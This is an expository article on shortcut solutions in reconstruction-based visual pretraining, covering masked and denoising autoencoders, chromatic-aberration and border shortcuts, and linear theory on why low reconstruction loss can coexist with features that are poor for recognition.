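# Shortcut Solutions in Reconstruction-Based Pretraining

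## What does a reconstruction objective ask for, and what counts as a shortcut?

Reconstruction-based pretraining trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The training program hides part of an input, such as some regions of a photograph or some words of a sentence, and adjusts the network until it restores the missing part well. Engineers then adapt the pretrained network to the tasks they care about, often with far fewer labelled examples than they would otherwise need. They hope that a network that can fill in the missing half of a dog in a photograph has learned something about dogs. A shortcut solution fills in the missing part without that knowledge, for instance by extending the colours at its edge.

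### One image, from patches to loss

*Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the masked autoencoder (MAE), which the book *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) calls a staple of learning without labels. MAE divides a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into 196 square patches and hides 147 of them at random, leaving 49 visible. The share of patches hidden, here 75%, is the masking ratio. The set of hidden patches is the mask, and MAE draws a new one on each pass over the photograph.

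Each visible patch enters the model as a token, a list of numbers computed from the patch's pixels and position. The encoder, a large network, turns the 49 tokens into features, which are lists of numbers that describe each patch in relation to the others. A much smaller decoder takes these features and 147 mask tokens, which are placeholders identical except for their positions, and predicts the pixel values of the hidden patches. The target is the true pixel values of those patches. After pretraining, engineers discard the decoder and apply the encoder to whole images.

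A single number, the loss, measures how far the output is from the target:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}_{x,M}\left[\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{i\in M}\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert \hat{x}_i-x_i\rVert^2\right],\qquad \hat{x}=g_\phi\big(f_\theta(x_{\bar M}),\,M\big)$$

Here $x$ is an image, and $x_i$ is the list of $d$ pixel values in patch $i$ (768 values for a colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels). $M$ is the set of hidden patches, $|M|$ is their number, and $x_{\bar M}$ denotes the visible patches. The encoder $f_\theta$ and decoder $g_\phi$ have weights $\theta$ and $\phi$, the adjustable numbers inside each network. The decoder's prediction for patch $i$ is $\hat{x}_i$. The squared double bars denote the sum of squared differences between the predicted and true pixel values, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over images and masks. Training changes $\theta$ and $\phi$ in many small steps, each intended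 to lower $\mathcal{L}$.

*A Mixture of Experts Foundation Model for Scanning Electron Microscopy Image Analysis* (2026) uses the absolute difference instead of the squared difference, because extreme values in microscope images would dominate a sum of squares. He and colleagues also tried rescaling the pixels of each target patch by that patch's own mean and spread, which produced somewhat better features. They summed the error over hidden patches only, since including the visible ones lowered accuracy on a later recognition task by about half a percentage point.

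The squared error is lowest when each guess equals the average of all the pixel values that could fill the gap, given what is visible. Any computation that comes close to this average will achieve an error close to the minimum. The formula has no term for objects, scenes or the usefulness of the features. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* points out that the features of a successful model must contain information about the masked patches as well as the visible ones, but this information may be no more than a patch's likely colour and the edges that run into it.

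### Linear probing and fine-tuning

Few people want a masked autoencoder to fill gaps. Researchers test what the encoder has learned on a labeled task, most often ImageNet-1K classification, which uses about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes.

In linear probing, researchers freeze the encoder, run whole images through it and train one linear layer on its features. This layer computes a weighted sum of the features for each class and predicts the class with the highest sum. Only the layer's weights change, so high accuracy means that a weighted sum of the existing features is enough to identify the class. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder's weights. Training on labels can then reorganize the features learned in pretraining or add features that pretraining missed, so a fine-tuned score means little without the score of the same network trained from random weights.

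A large version of He and colleagues' model reached 73.5% accuracy with linear probing and 84.9% with fine-tuning. Without pretraining, the network reached 82.5%, so pretraining added 2.4 points to the fine-tuning result. The two procedures can also rank methods differently. MoCo v3, which learns by comparing altered views of images instead of filling in missing parts, scored higher than the masked autoencoder under linear probing (77.6% against 75.8% after longer pretraining) but lower under fine-tuning (84.1% against 85.9%). Researchers still disagree about which comparison is fairer.

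### Stars, moons and the intended rule

The usual definition of a shortcut comes from work on classifiers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) treats every trained network as a decision rule, a mapping from inputs to outputs, and groups these rules by how broadly they succeed. Its toy example is the task of deciding whether a picture shows a star or a moon. In the training pictures, every star is at the top right or bottom left, and every moon is at the top left or bottom right.

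| Decision rule | Training pictures | New pictures, same source | Pictures with the shapes moved | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-solution | fails | fails | fails | "star" whenever there is a white pixel |
| Overfitting solution | works | fails | fails | recall of each training picture |
| Shortcut | works | works | fails | "star" at the top right or bottom left |
| Intended solution | works | works | works | judge by shape |

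Geirhos and colleagues trained a small, fully connected network with three layers on this task. It easily classified new pictures from the same source, but its accuracy fell to chance when they moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned to classify them by location.

The usual safeguard in machine learning, testing on a random part of the data set aside before training, could not have caught this. A random split gives both parts the same distribution, so any regularity in one recurs in the other. The held-out stars sit in the same two corners as the training stars. A rule based on location and a rule based on shape give the same answer for every picture, so no score computed from those answers can distinguish the two rules, and adding more pictures from the same source would not help.

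A test can expose a shortcut only if it breaks the cue the shortcut depends on, so someone must first suspect that cue. In the toy data, moons are also smaller than stars, so counting white pixels works too. Testing on pictures with random sizes would expose a network that counts pixels but not one that uses location. The architecture also matters because a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have learned the location rule.

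Nothing in the training data marks shape as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder", even if most people would pick the same one.

### What changes when there are no labels

The definition needs adjusting for pretraining, where a shortcut is a way of achieving low loss without using the kind of information the designer meant the model to learn. The practical test is whether the features are useful for other tasks, whereas for a classifier it was whether performance held up on different kinds of data. For example, a model that fills gaps by blending the surrounding colours can do so on held-out photographs, and perhaps nearly as well on kinds of photograph it never met in training, because colours vary smoothly in almost all of them. By the standard of the table, it could pass for the intended solution, but its features hold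 little that would help to tell a dog from a cat.

*Selective Masking based Self-Supervised Learning for Image Semantic Segmentation* (2025) reports that masks scattered at random gave a lower reconstruction loss than masks that covered whole buildings. It suggests that with random masks the model could "connect the dots" between visible patches, and so learned fewer features. This explanation is an interpretation of sample reconstructions, since the paper did not measure what the network computed. A poor result on another task is also evidence of a shortcut, but it isn't proof, because a small model, a short training run or an ill-matched task can have the same effect.

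"Intended" refers to the designer's purpose, which the loss does not contain. Suppose a company trains the same network with the same loss to repair scratched photographs. Blending the surrounding colours is then the intended solution, although the same behaviour would be a shortcut in a pretraining project with identical code.

Some other failures look similar and have different causes. A model that has memorised its training photographs restores a hidden face by recall; its loss is low on those photographs and higher on new ones, so held-out data does reveal it. Collapse means that a network gives nearly the same features for every input. Doersch, Gupta and Efros (2015), in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction*, met it while training a network to choose among eight answers. The activations in two late layers all went to zero, and the network gave each answer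 the same probability whatever the input. Such a network has not solved its training task at all, whereas a shortcut does solve it. (The cure was batch normalisation, a rescaling step that forces activations to vary between examples.)

Geirhos and colleagues count spurious correlations with labels as shortcuts, but these arise in the labelled task. In one of their examples, a pneumonia detector identified the hospital, partly from a metal token visible on the X-ray, and combined this with the hospital's pneumonia rate. In another, a classifier relies on grass to recognise cows. Pretraining on unlabelled pictures cannot produce the second error by itself, because it has no "cow" label. A classifier built on an encoder with excellent features for both cows and grass may still use only the grass.

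### Copying, and the denoising answer

Shortcuts in reconstruction are older than masked autoencoders. A plain autoencoder has no mask, so its encoder receives the whole input and its decoder must reproduce it. *Stacked Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent et al., 2010) explains why such a network can learn nothing useful. If the features contain at least as many numbers as the input, the network can pass the input through unchanged. In the linear case, the encoder can multiply the input by any invertible matrix $W$, and the decoder can multiply the result by $W^{-1}$. The error is then zero, although the features are only a linear transformation of the input.

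The traditional remedy was a bottleneck, a feature list shorter than the input. This rules out perfect copying, but the learned features may still be uninteresting. With linear layers and squared error, a bottleneck amounts to principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data vary most. Vincent and colleagues trained on image patches of 12 by 12 pixels and found that a bottleneck of 50 units learned detectors for small local blobs. With 200 units, more than the 144 pixels of the input, the learned weights looked random.

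Two years earlier, the same group had proposed a different answer in *Extracting and Composing Robust Features with Denoising Autoencoders* (Vincent, Larochelle and colleagues, 2008). They set a random share of each input's values to zero and trained the network to output the undamaged original. Copying the input now reproduces the damage, so it no longer gives the lowest loss, and the representation can have more dimensions than the input without harm. The masked autoencoder descends directly from this denoising autoencoder. Researchers had also trained networks to undo damage in 1987, but they did so to count how many patterns a network could store, so they wanted the memorisation that would be a failure in a denoising autoencoder.

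The 2008 experiments compared networks of three hidden layers, pretrained with or without damaged inputs and then fine-tuned. Damaging the inputs reduced the error from 23.00% to 16.68% on handwritten digits with photographic backgrounds, and from 51.93% to 44.49% when the digits were also rotated. It did not help networks tell convex from non-convex shapes. In the 2010 work, training with noise on natural images produced weights that detect oriented edges, but a penalty on large weights did not do so at any of the ten strengths tried.

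A later analysis makes the difference exact for a very small case. *The hidden advantage of mask resampling* (2026) considers an autoencoder with a single linear unit. Without a mask, the best solution points along the direction of largest variance, as in principal component analysis. With masks, the quantity that training favours is

$$\rho(1-\rho)\,\mathbf{r}^{\top}(\Sigma-\operatorname{diag}\Sigma)\,\mathbf{r},$$

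where $\mathbf{r}$ is the unit's direction, $\Sigma$ the table of how strongly each pair of input values varies together, and $\rho(1-\rho)$ the hidden share times the visible share. Subtracting the diagonal removes the variance that each value shares only with itself. Noise confined to one pixel therefore stops counting, and what remains is correlation between different parts of the input. Two pixels may correlate because they belong to the same dog, or merely because they are neighbours, and the expression treats both alike.

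Vincent and colleagues had seen this difficulty in its simplest form. If the values of an input come in identical pairs, a model that must predict one hidden value from all the others can copy its twin without learning any other dependency. They made this harder by hiding more of the input. When each value is hidden independently, raising the probability of hiding it from 25% to 75% lowers the chance that a hidden value's twin is visible from 75% to 25%.

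### Colour fringes

Doersch and colleagues tried to avoid reconstruction, arguing that pixels are much harder to predict than words because the same object can produce a huge variety of them. They instead gave their network two patches from one photograph and trained it to predict which of eight neighbouring positions the second occupied relative to the first. Someone who recognises a cat's ear and a cat's eye can tell where one lies relative to the other, so the researchers expected the task to teach the network about objects and their parts.

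They foresaw some shortcuts, such as a line or texture that runs from one patch into the next and reveals how the patches are arranged. To prevent this, they left a gap of 48 pixels between patches of 96 by 96 pixels and shifted each patch at random by up to 7 pixels. They then looked at which patches the network treated as similar and found that some had nothing in common except their position in the photograph.

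The cause was chromatic aberration. A lens bends different wavelengths by slightly different amounts, and in some cameras this shrinks one colour channel, usually green, towards the centre of the image. This leaves faint green and magenta fringes along edges, with a direction and width that depend on the edge's position relative to the centre. A network that detects these fringes can work out where each patch came from in the image, and so the relative position of any two patches, regardless of what they depict.

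To test the explanation, Doersch and colleagues trained a separate network to predict the absolute coordinates of single patches. On the tenth of images where it did best, its typical error was 0.255, compared with 0.371 for always guessing the centre. When they removed the green–magenta component from every pixel, a change almost invisible to the eye, the error rose to 0.321. As another remedy, they dropped two of the three colour channels at random and replaced them with faint noise. On a standard object-detection benchmark, networks pretrained with these remedies scored 45.7% and 46.3% respectively, compared with 39.8% without pretraining. They gave no detection score for a network pretrained without either remedy, so these figures do not show how much harm the fringes did.

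Removing a cue can also remove useful information. Mundhenk, Ho and Chen objected in *Improvements to context based self-supervised learning* (2017) that dropping channels prevents a network from learning colour patterns. They instead blurred the colour and left brightness sharp, which raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average over three datasets and by 2.0 points on bird species, where colour matters most. They also doubted that matching lines across patch borders is entirely harmful, since it may help a network form simple features early on.

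The patch-position task is not reconstruction, because the network outputs one of eight labels instead of restoring part of an image. A masked autoencoder is given the position of every patch, so it has no need to infer position from colour fringes. The case still matters because the designers also aimed to learn features for other uses, and they had neither planned for the fringe cue nor noticed it by eye. They discovered it by inspecting the features, and testing on held-out images would not have revealed it because photographs from the same collection have the same fringes.

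## Why can a low reconstruction loss go with poor features?

The loss alone may not distinguish a network that recognises dogs from one that only blends colours. This is partly because squared error depends on the features only through the decoder's output. Two encoders that lead to the same output therefore have the same loss, whatever else their features contain.

### Features sufficient for the best guess

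Let $v$ be the visible part of an image, $t$ the hidden pixels, and $z=f(v)$ the features that the encoder computes from $v$. Take one fixed mask, to keep the notation short. The decoder receives only $z$, so it makes the same guess $a$ for all images that share these features. Its expected error on them is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert t-a\rVert^2 \mid z\big]=\operatorname{Var}(t\mid z)+\lVert a-\mathbb{E}[t\mid z]\rVert^2 .$$

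$\operatorname{Var}(t\mid z)$ is the variance of the hidden pixels among the images that share $z$, added up over the pixels. The decoder cannot change it, but it can bring the last term to zero by guessing the average, $\mathbb{E}[t\mid z]$. With the best decoder, the loss is therefore the average of $\operatorname{Var}(t\mid z)$, which splits into two parts:

$$\min_g \mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\operatorname{Var}(t\mid z)=\mathbb{E}\operatorname{Var}(t\mid v)+\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbb{E}[t\mid v]-\mathbb{E}[t\mid z]\rVert^2 .$$

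The first part is the uncertainty that remains when every visible pixel is known, about details such as the exact position of each hidden blade of grass. No encoder can reduce it. The second part is the average squared distance between the best guess from the whole visible part and the best guess from the features alone. It is zero once the features are enough to compute the best guess from the whole visible part, and then no change to the encoder can lower the loss further.

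Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *JEPA Learns What the Mask Leaves Unrecoverable*, state this argument as an inequality for models that predict learned features, but the algebra is the same for pixels. (With absolute instead of squared error, the median replaces the average.) They apply it to low-level priors, simple assumptions such as smoothness that let a model fill a gap without knowing what the image shows. If interpolation from nearby pixels predicts the target almost as well as the whole visible part could, an encoder that only interpolates is almost optimal.

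Suppose interpolation has an average error of 0.105 and the best possible guess has an error of 0.100. Recognising every object in every photograph could then lower the loss by at most 0.005. Someone watching the loss during training would hardly notice this drop, even though the features that produce it might be all a classifier needs.

By this argument, a network may learn only to interpolate, but it need not. An encoder that passes on every visible pixel also reaches the minimum loss, as does one that recognises the dog and keeps its colours. Where recognising the object changes the best guess for the hidden pixels, as it might for a hidden eye in a visible face, an encoder that only interpolates has a higher loss. The formula also assumes a perfect decoder, but the decoder in He and colleagues' masked autoencoder is small, so the encoder must supply information in a form that a small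 network can use.

### A code with room for one number

When the features can't hold all the information in the input, the loss also affects which information the encoder drops. For example, an input might consist of two independent quantities, each with an average of zero. One is brightness, with variance 9. The other is a class signal, which is +1 for dogs and −1 for cats and so has variance 1. The encoder can keep only one, but the decoder must reproduce both.

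If the encoder keeps the brightness, the decoder restores it exactly and outputs 0 for the class signal, which leaves an error of 1. If the encoder keeps the class signal instead, the decoder outputs the average brightness, which leaves an error of 9. A classifier using the first encoder's code would do no better than chance, while one using the second's would identify every animal, even though the second encoder's reconstruction error is nine times as high.

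The preference depends on scale. If the class signal were ±4 instead of ±1, its variance would be 16, and keeping it would give the lower error. Rescaling the target can therefore change what an encoder keeps. He et al. rescaled the target patch by patch, which improved their features, perhaps partly because it removed each patch's overall brightness.

A longer code removes the conflict, because the encoder can keep both quantities if it has two numbers. A sufficiently flexible encoder could also store both in one number, for example by adding 1,000 to the brightness of every dog. The example therefore applies most directly to encoders that are linear or have limited capacity.

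### Pixel variance and recognition

Balestriero and LeCun (2024), in *Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features For Perception*, made the same comparison for real images. They began with a linear encoder $V$ that reduces each image to $K$ numbers, which a linear classifier $W$ and a linear decoder $Z$ share. The combined loss is

$$\lVert W^{\top}V^{\top}X-Y\rVert^2+\lambda\,\lVert Z^{\top}V^{\top}X-X\rVert^2 ,$$

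where $X$ holds the images, $Y$ their labels, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of reconstruction. They solved this exactly. At $\lambda=0$ the solution is ordinary least-squares regression on the labels. As $\lambda$ grows without limit, it becomes principal component analysis, so the encoder keeps the $K$ directions with the most pixel variance. In the example above, that direction is brightness.

The best encoder stays the same for every $\lambda$ only if the $K$ leading directions of the images and of the labels span the same space. Balestriero and LeCun never found this in practice, so they measured how much of the label structure the first $K$ principal components can predict. On images without backgrounds, reconstruction and classification agreed well with a code one fifth as long as the input. Agreement was worse for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, which has similar small photographs but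 a tenth as many classes. On TinyImagenet, whose photographs are larger and more varied, agreement rose in proportion to the length of the code and was complete only when the code was as long as the input.

These results concern linear networks. Balestriero and LeCun also proved that the linear analysis holds for a powerful nonlinear encoder with a linear decoder, and for any decoder at the very start of training. Their proof does not cover a fully trained masked autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder.

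"Learning by Reconstruction Produces Uninformative Features for Perception" (Balestriero and LeCun, 2024) makes three claims, the first of which, called misalignment, is that the features that reconstruct best are the least informative for perception. To test this, Balestriero and LeCun filtered the TinyImagenet photographs before training a classifier on them. The classifier reached 45% test accuracy with only the leading principal components, which held 90% of the pixel variance, and 55% with only the trailing components, which held 20%. The shares add up to more than 100% because the two sets overlap. The trailing components also gave higher accuracy on other datasets, except for images without backgrounds.

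This experiment measures what information each part of an image contains, not what an autoencoder learned. The trailing set probably also had many more components, because a few directions account for most of the variance in natural images, and the larger number may have helped the classifier. But squared error depends on how much variance the components carry, not how many there are, so an encoder with limited capacity would still drop the more useful trailing set first.

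The second claim is that the problem is ill-conditioned, meaning that a network learns some directions far more slowly than others. If the network in the brightness example has a separate weight for each quantity and both weights start at zero, gradient descent with small steps shrinks the gap between each weight and its ideal value at a rate proportional to that quantity's variance. By the time the gap for the class signal has halved, the gap for brightness has halved nine times, to 1/512 of its original size. In natural images, the variances fall off roughly exponentially from one component to the next, so the differences in speed are much greater. Balestriero and LeCun tracked several deep autoencoders during training and saw the leading components appear first. They suggest this is why masked autoencoders keep improving after 1,600 passes over ImageNet, long after their reconstructions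 look convincing.

### Equal loss, unequal features

Balestriero and LeCun's third claim is that networks with the same reconstruction error can differ greatly in usefulness, which makes the problem ill-posed. They trained pairs of autoencoders on ten classes of ImageNet photographs. One network in each pair learned only to reconstruct, while the other also learned from the labels through a classifier attached to its features. Both had the same reconstruction error on training and test images, but classification accuracy ranged from 50% to almost 90% at a given error.

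The better networks had help from labels, so the experiment proves that good features can coexist with a given reconstruction error, but not that reconstruction alone would lead to them. It also shows that accurate reconstruction did not require poor features. With enough room in the code, an encoder can add the information needed for recognition with almost no increase or decrease in reconstruction loss.

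Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025), in *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, trained masked autoencoders of different depths on CIFAR-10 without labels. More decoder layers lowered the reconstruction error, but linear probing was most accurate with only two to four. Smaller patches and lower masking ratios also reduced the error, because visible pixels were then closer to the gaps, but probing accuracy showed no clear trend with the masking ratio. A researcher who chose among these models by their loss would often have missed the one with the best features.

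### Why noise and masks differ

Masked autoencoders nevertheless learn useful features, in large part because of the mask. In *How Mask Matters* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2022), removing the mask lowered linear-probing accuracy on a 100-class subset of ImageNet from 61.2% to 17.4%.

Other ways of damaging the input may not have this effect. Balestriero and LeCun proved that, in a linear autoencoder, adding independent Gaussian noise to every pixel makes no difference to later classification, whatever the task. The encoder ranks each direction by the score

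$$\frac{\lambda_i^2}{\lambda_i+\sigma^2},$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the images along direction $i$ and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise. The score always increases with $\lambda_i$, so noise never changes the order. In the brightness example, noise of variance 1 gives scores of 8.1 for brightness and 0.5 for the class signal. With noise of variance 100, the scores are about 0.74 and 0.01. An encoder with room for one number keeps the brightness in both cases.

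The proof does not extend to nonlinear networks. In a linear network, Gaussian noise acts as a penalty on large weights, but in Vincent and colleagues' nonlinear networks, training with noise produced edge detectors and penalizing large weights did not.

Masking can change the order even in a linear network. *Understanding and Enhancing Mask-Based Pretraining towards Universal Representations* (2025) treats the linear case as separate regressions, one for each value to be restored. A masked value is entered as zero, so it cannot help predict itself.

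Suppose that an image in the brightness example has two patches, one of them hidden, and that the class signal is the same in both. If brightness varies independently from patch to patch, the visible patch's brightness doesn't help predict the hidden patch. Keeping brightness leaves an error of 10 and keeping the class signal leaves an error of 9, so the encoder now does better to keep the class signal. But if a lamp brightens the whole scene, both patches have the same brightness. The errors are then 1 and 9, as they were without masking, and the encoder again does better to keep brightness.

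*The hidden advantage of mask resampling* proves a result of the first kind. In its model, the input values share a hidden structure but differ in how noisy they are. A linear masked autoencoder recovers the structure from a number of examples proportional to the number of input values. Under further conditions on the noise, principal component analysis finds a direction almost unrelated to the structure, however large the constant of proportionality is. The result does not cover variation that many patches share, like the lamplight.

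Balestriero and LeCun calculated how masking affects the agreement between reconstruction and classification, and the results were mixed. They varied the share of hidden pixels from 0% to 99% and used square masks 1, 2 and 4 pixels wide. Masking improved the agreement on CIFAR-100, especially for short codes. On a dataset of Arabic digits, where agreement was already good, every mask wider than one pixel made it worse.

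### What the visible and hidden parts share

A visible patch helps a model reconstruct a hidden one only through the information the two share. Theories of masked pretraining differ mainly in their assumptions about what that information is.

Bisulco and colleagues assume only correlations between pixels. They rewrote the average loss of a linear masked autoencoder as

$$\lVert X-(1-m)XAB\rVert^2+m(1-m)\lVert GAB\rVert^2 ,$$

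where each row of $X$ is an image, $A$ is the encoder, $B$ is the decoder, and $m$ is the probability of hiding a patch. The first term is an ordinary reconstruction error. In the second, $G$ contains the correlations between pixels of the same patch and leaves out those between patches. This term is a penalty, and it is smaller when a prediction draws a little on many patches than when it draws heavily on one. The network therefore tends to learn features that recur across patches. If pixels correlate only within patches, the masked and unmasked autoencoders have identical solutions.

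Recurring features need not be meaningful. Bisulco and colleagues applied their solution to a ring of 32 values in which each value tends to match its neighbours. They divided the ring into patches of eight and hid each patch with probability one half. The masked encoder gave most weight to the values at the edges of patches, which predict the adjoining patches best because they are closest to them. This simple form of interpolation is the best solution to that masked task.

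In *Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2023) assume a much richer structure, in which hidden causes arranged in levels generate every image. Causes near the top correspond to properties such as an object's identity or shape, and lower ones to finer properties such as texture. The pixels come last and don't influence one another directly. Each step is invertible, so no information is lost.

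Under these assumptions, they proved that every mask determines a smallest set of causes that accounts for everything the visible and hidden parts share. An encoder trained with that mask recovers this set if it has the right number of dimensions and the encoder and decoder together are invertible. If the shared causes are high in the hierarchy, the network has learned something about objects.

Here, "recovers" means only that each setting of the causes corresponds to exactly one setting of the features. The features could still scramble the causes in a complicated way that a linear probe could not read. Bisulco and colleagues point out that nobody has established that natural images follow such a hierarchy. The theorem also allows the shared causes to be low-level, in which case it describes a shortcut.

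Pan, Zhou and Yan (2022), in *Towards Understanding Why Mask Reconstruction Pretraining Helps in Downstream Tasks*, follow the training process in a small convolutional network. They assume that each class has several independent visual cues, such as a car's wheels, windows and headlights. They also assume that most images show all the cues of their class, while a minority show mainly one. Each cue appears in several patches, so hiding some of those patches leaves others visible.

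They proved that, after masked pretraining, at least one filter in the encoder responds to each sign and no filter responds strongly to more than one. After fine-tuning, the network classifies nearly all new images correctly. A network trained only on labels tends to learn one sign per class, which depends on its random starting weights, and fails on about half of the images that show mainly a single sign. In an experiment with ResNet50, a much larger convolutional network, pretraining raised ImageNet accuracy from 76.2% to 78.0% and the score on an object-detection benchmark from 58.8 to 63.2.

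The proof depends heavily on the assumption that every strong pattern in an image indicates some class and that everything else is weak noise. The assumed images have nothing like lamplight, smooth skies or a texture that continues across a patch border. Pan and colleagues therefore show that masked pretraining can learn all the recurring patterns in a dataset, but they assume that these patterns are useful for classification.

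### Images that share a hidden patch

Zhang, Wang and Wang explain the benefit of masks by comparing different images. They start from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to two altered versions of one photograph, known as a positive pair. A masked autoencoder has no such pairs in its loss, but they argue that the mask creates some. If the hidden parts of two car photographs look the same, such as a piece of tyre, the network must produce the same output from two different sets of visible patches, which pushes it to give the two cars similar features.

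Their main theorem turns this into a lower bound on the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}\ \ge\ -\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[h(v)^{\top}h(v^{+})\big]-\varepsilon+\text{const},$$

where $v$ and $v^{+}$ are visible parts that share a hidden part, and $h$ is the output of the encoder and decoder together. The bound assumes that all outputs have the same length and that, for the given decoder, some encoder can reproduce its whole input with an error of at most $\varepsilon$. A low loss then implies that outputs for such pairs are similar.

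The theorem concerns outputs, so to extend it to features, Zhang and colleagues assume that the decoder never stretches or shrinks distances beyond a fixed factor. This assumption rules out a decoder that turns very different features into the same guess, which the loss alone does not rule out. The pairs may also be unhelpful. For example, a hidden patch of blue sky can link an aeroplane to a seagull, and pulling the two together makes them harder to tell apart. As a further objection, Bisulco and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Littwin and colleagues, which found that masked autoencoders and contrastive methods learn different features.

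If training only pulled features together, they could all become identical, which is called collapse. Zhang and colleagues show that reconstruction prevents this, because a network with constant features has a loss at least as large as the variance of the target. However, the features can still partially collapse, so that they differ but occupy few dimensions. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of a dataset in which each image is one patch repeated many times and no two images share a patch. Any visible patch then identifies the image, so the encoder can output a serial number and the decoder can use that number to look up the image. The loss is zero for every mask that leaves a patch visible, yet all the features lie on a single line, in an order that may be unrelated to the images' content.

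Such a network has memorised its dataset, so it would reconstruct new images poorly. But the 2022 paper found a weaker version of the problem in real training. On ImageNet-100, the features of a masked autoencoder occupied fewer and fewer effective dimensions as training went on. Adding a small penalty for similarity between the features of unrelated images raised linear-probing accuracy on ImageNet-1K from 55.4% to 58.5%, while accuracy after fine-tuning hardly changed (82.9% and 83.0%). Increasing the penalty tenfold reduced accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 45.1%, compared with 61.2% with no penalty.

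### Predictions for masking ratio and patch size

Kong and colleagues predict that the gaps in a mask should be moderate in size and hide a moderate share of the image. If the gaps are small, a hidden patch and its surroundings share low-level causes such as local texture, and the encoder recovers those. If almost everything is hidden, the few visible patches are too small a sample to reveal a high-level cause, so the encoder again recovers low-level ones.

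Their ImageNet experiments only partly support their predictions. Linear-probing accuracy peaked at a masking ratio of 75% but was higher at 90% than at 50%, which fits poorly with the claim that very high ratios resemble very low ones. They also varied the width of the masked squares while keeping the network's patches at 8 pixels. Accuracy was 62.6% for squares 8 pixels wide, 69.0% for 16 and 73.3% for 32. The paper's text describes a sharp drop at 32 pixels, but its table shows a rise, so the predicted decline does not appear in the range tested.

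Zhang and colleagues describe the masking ratio as a compromise. Hiding more of each image makes the remaining views of different cars more alike, which creates more useful pairs, but hiding too much also makes cars resemble other things. On CIFAR-10, they divided the average distance between images of the same class by the distance between images of different classes, and this ratio was lowest when 70% of each image was hidden. For a toy dataset with two classes that share few patches, the 2026 paper proves that its bound on classification error is lowest at some masking ratio between 50% and 100%. An estimate from 2,000 ImageNet-100 photographs puts the best value near 80%, but it requires labels and depends on how the calculation weighs the two effects. Both papers take the division into patches as given, so they do not predict a best patch size.

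Bisulco and colleagues' linear analysis predicts that increasing either the patch size or the masking ratio makes the network use more distant pixels. In nonlinear networks, they found this effect clearly for patch size but only weakly for masking ratio. Using more distant pixels does not necessarily produce better features, however. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, small patches with a high masking ratio gave the best probing accuracy, and the best ratio fell as the patches grew. Image size may explain why this differs from the ImageNet results for large squares, since a CIFAR-10 image is only 32 pixels wide and squares as large as those would cover all of it.

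Pan and colleagues' main theorems do not identify a best masking ratio or patch size. Balestriero and LeCun expect the best mask to vary from one dataset to another, as it did in their calculations. Their equations can show, without labels, that a type of noise, such as Gaussian noise, will have no effect on any later task. If the noise does have an effect, telling whether it helps or harms requires knowing the task.

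## How does a model fill in images and video without recognising their content?

Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, and most points in a video change little from one frame to the next. A network can therefore restore much of a hidden region by blending or copying the nearest visible pixels. How well this works depends on how far away those pixels are, so the size, shape and position of the gaps matter as well as the share of the image they cover.

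### Predicting a value from its neighbours

Take a row of brightness values with an average of zero and equal variance. Adjacent values have a correlation of 0.95, and the correlation decays geometrically, so values $d$ steps apart have a correlation of $a=0.95^d$. Suppose that $x_0$ is hidden and that the nearest visible values lie $d$ steps away on each side. The best linear guess, and the share of the variance that it leaves over, are

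$$\hat{x}_0=\frac{a}{1+a^2}\,(x_{-d}+x_{d}),\qquad \frac{\operatorname{Var}(x_0-\hat{x}_0)}{\operatorname{Var}(x_0)}=\frac{1-a^2}{1+a^2}.$$

When both neighbours are visible, $d$ is 1 and the guess is almost exactly their average, which leaves about 5% of the variance unexplained. When the nearest visible values are eight steps away, about 39% is left unexplained. Values farther out don't improve either guess, because under geometric decay they add no information to the nearest ones.

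A pixel in the middle of a 16-pixel patch is about eight steps from the patch's edge. By this estimate, blending the visible pixels on either side would account for about 60% of its variance. Recognising the content of a photograph might explain some of the rest, though no knowledge could do so for a row of random numbers. A wider gap leaves more variance for recognition to explain, but also more that can't be predicted from the visible part at all.

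### A hole in the same place every time

In *Context Encoders*, Pathak, Krähenbühl and colleagues (2016) trained a convolutional network to fill large holes in photographs. They set the pixels in the hole to zero, computed features from the rest of the picture, and used a decoder to predict the missing pixels. They expected a large hole to keep the network from relying on nearby pixels. They also pointed out that the colour fringes that had misled Doersch and colleagues' network would not help predict pixels.

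Another shortcut appeared when the hole was always a square in the centre of the image. The network filled it quite well, but it learned low-level features tied to the hole's border, which was in the same place in every training picture. People later use these features on whole photographs, which have no such border.

Pathak and colleagues then removed several smaller blocks at random positions, covering up to a quarter of the image. These blocks still had straight edges that a filter could detect, so the researchers also cut out irregular shapes, using deformed object outlines from another dataset placed at arbitrary positions. Random blocks and random shapes produced similarly general features, and both did much better than the central square. The fixed position therefore seems to have done more harm than the straight edges.

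The border caused a second problem when the researchers added a discriminator, a network that learns to tell real pictures from generated ones, to make the fillings sharper. A discriminator that also received the surroundings could simply look for the seam between real and generated pixels, so they stopped giving it the surroundings.

### Removing patches instead of blanking them

MAE's encoder receives only the unmasked patches, with nothing in place of the masked ones. The program shuffles the list of patch tokens, deletes the last 75% and passes the rest to the encoder, a vision transformer in which every token can use information from every other. The program then appends the mask tokens, reverses the shuffle to return each token to its place, and adds position codes that mark each token's location. The decoder, a second transformer, processes the full list with less than a tenth of the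 encoder's computation per token.

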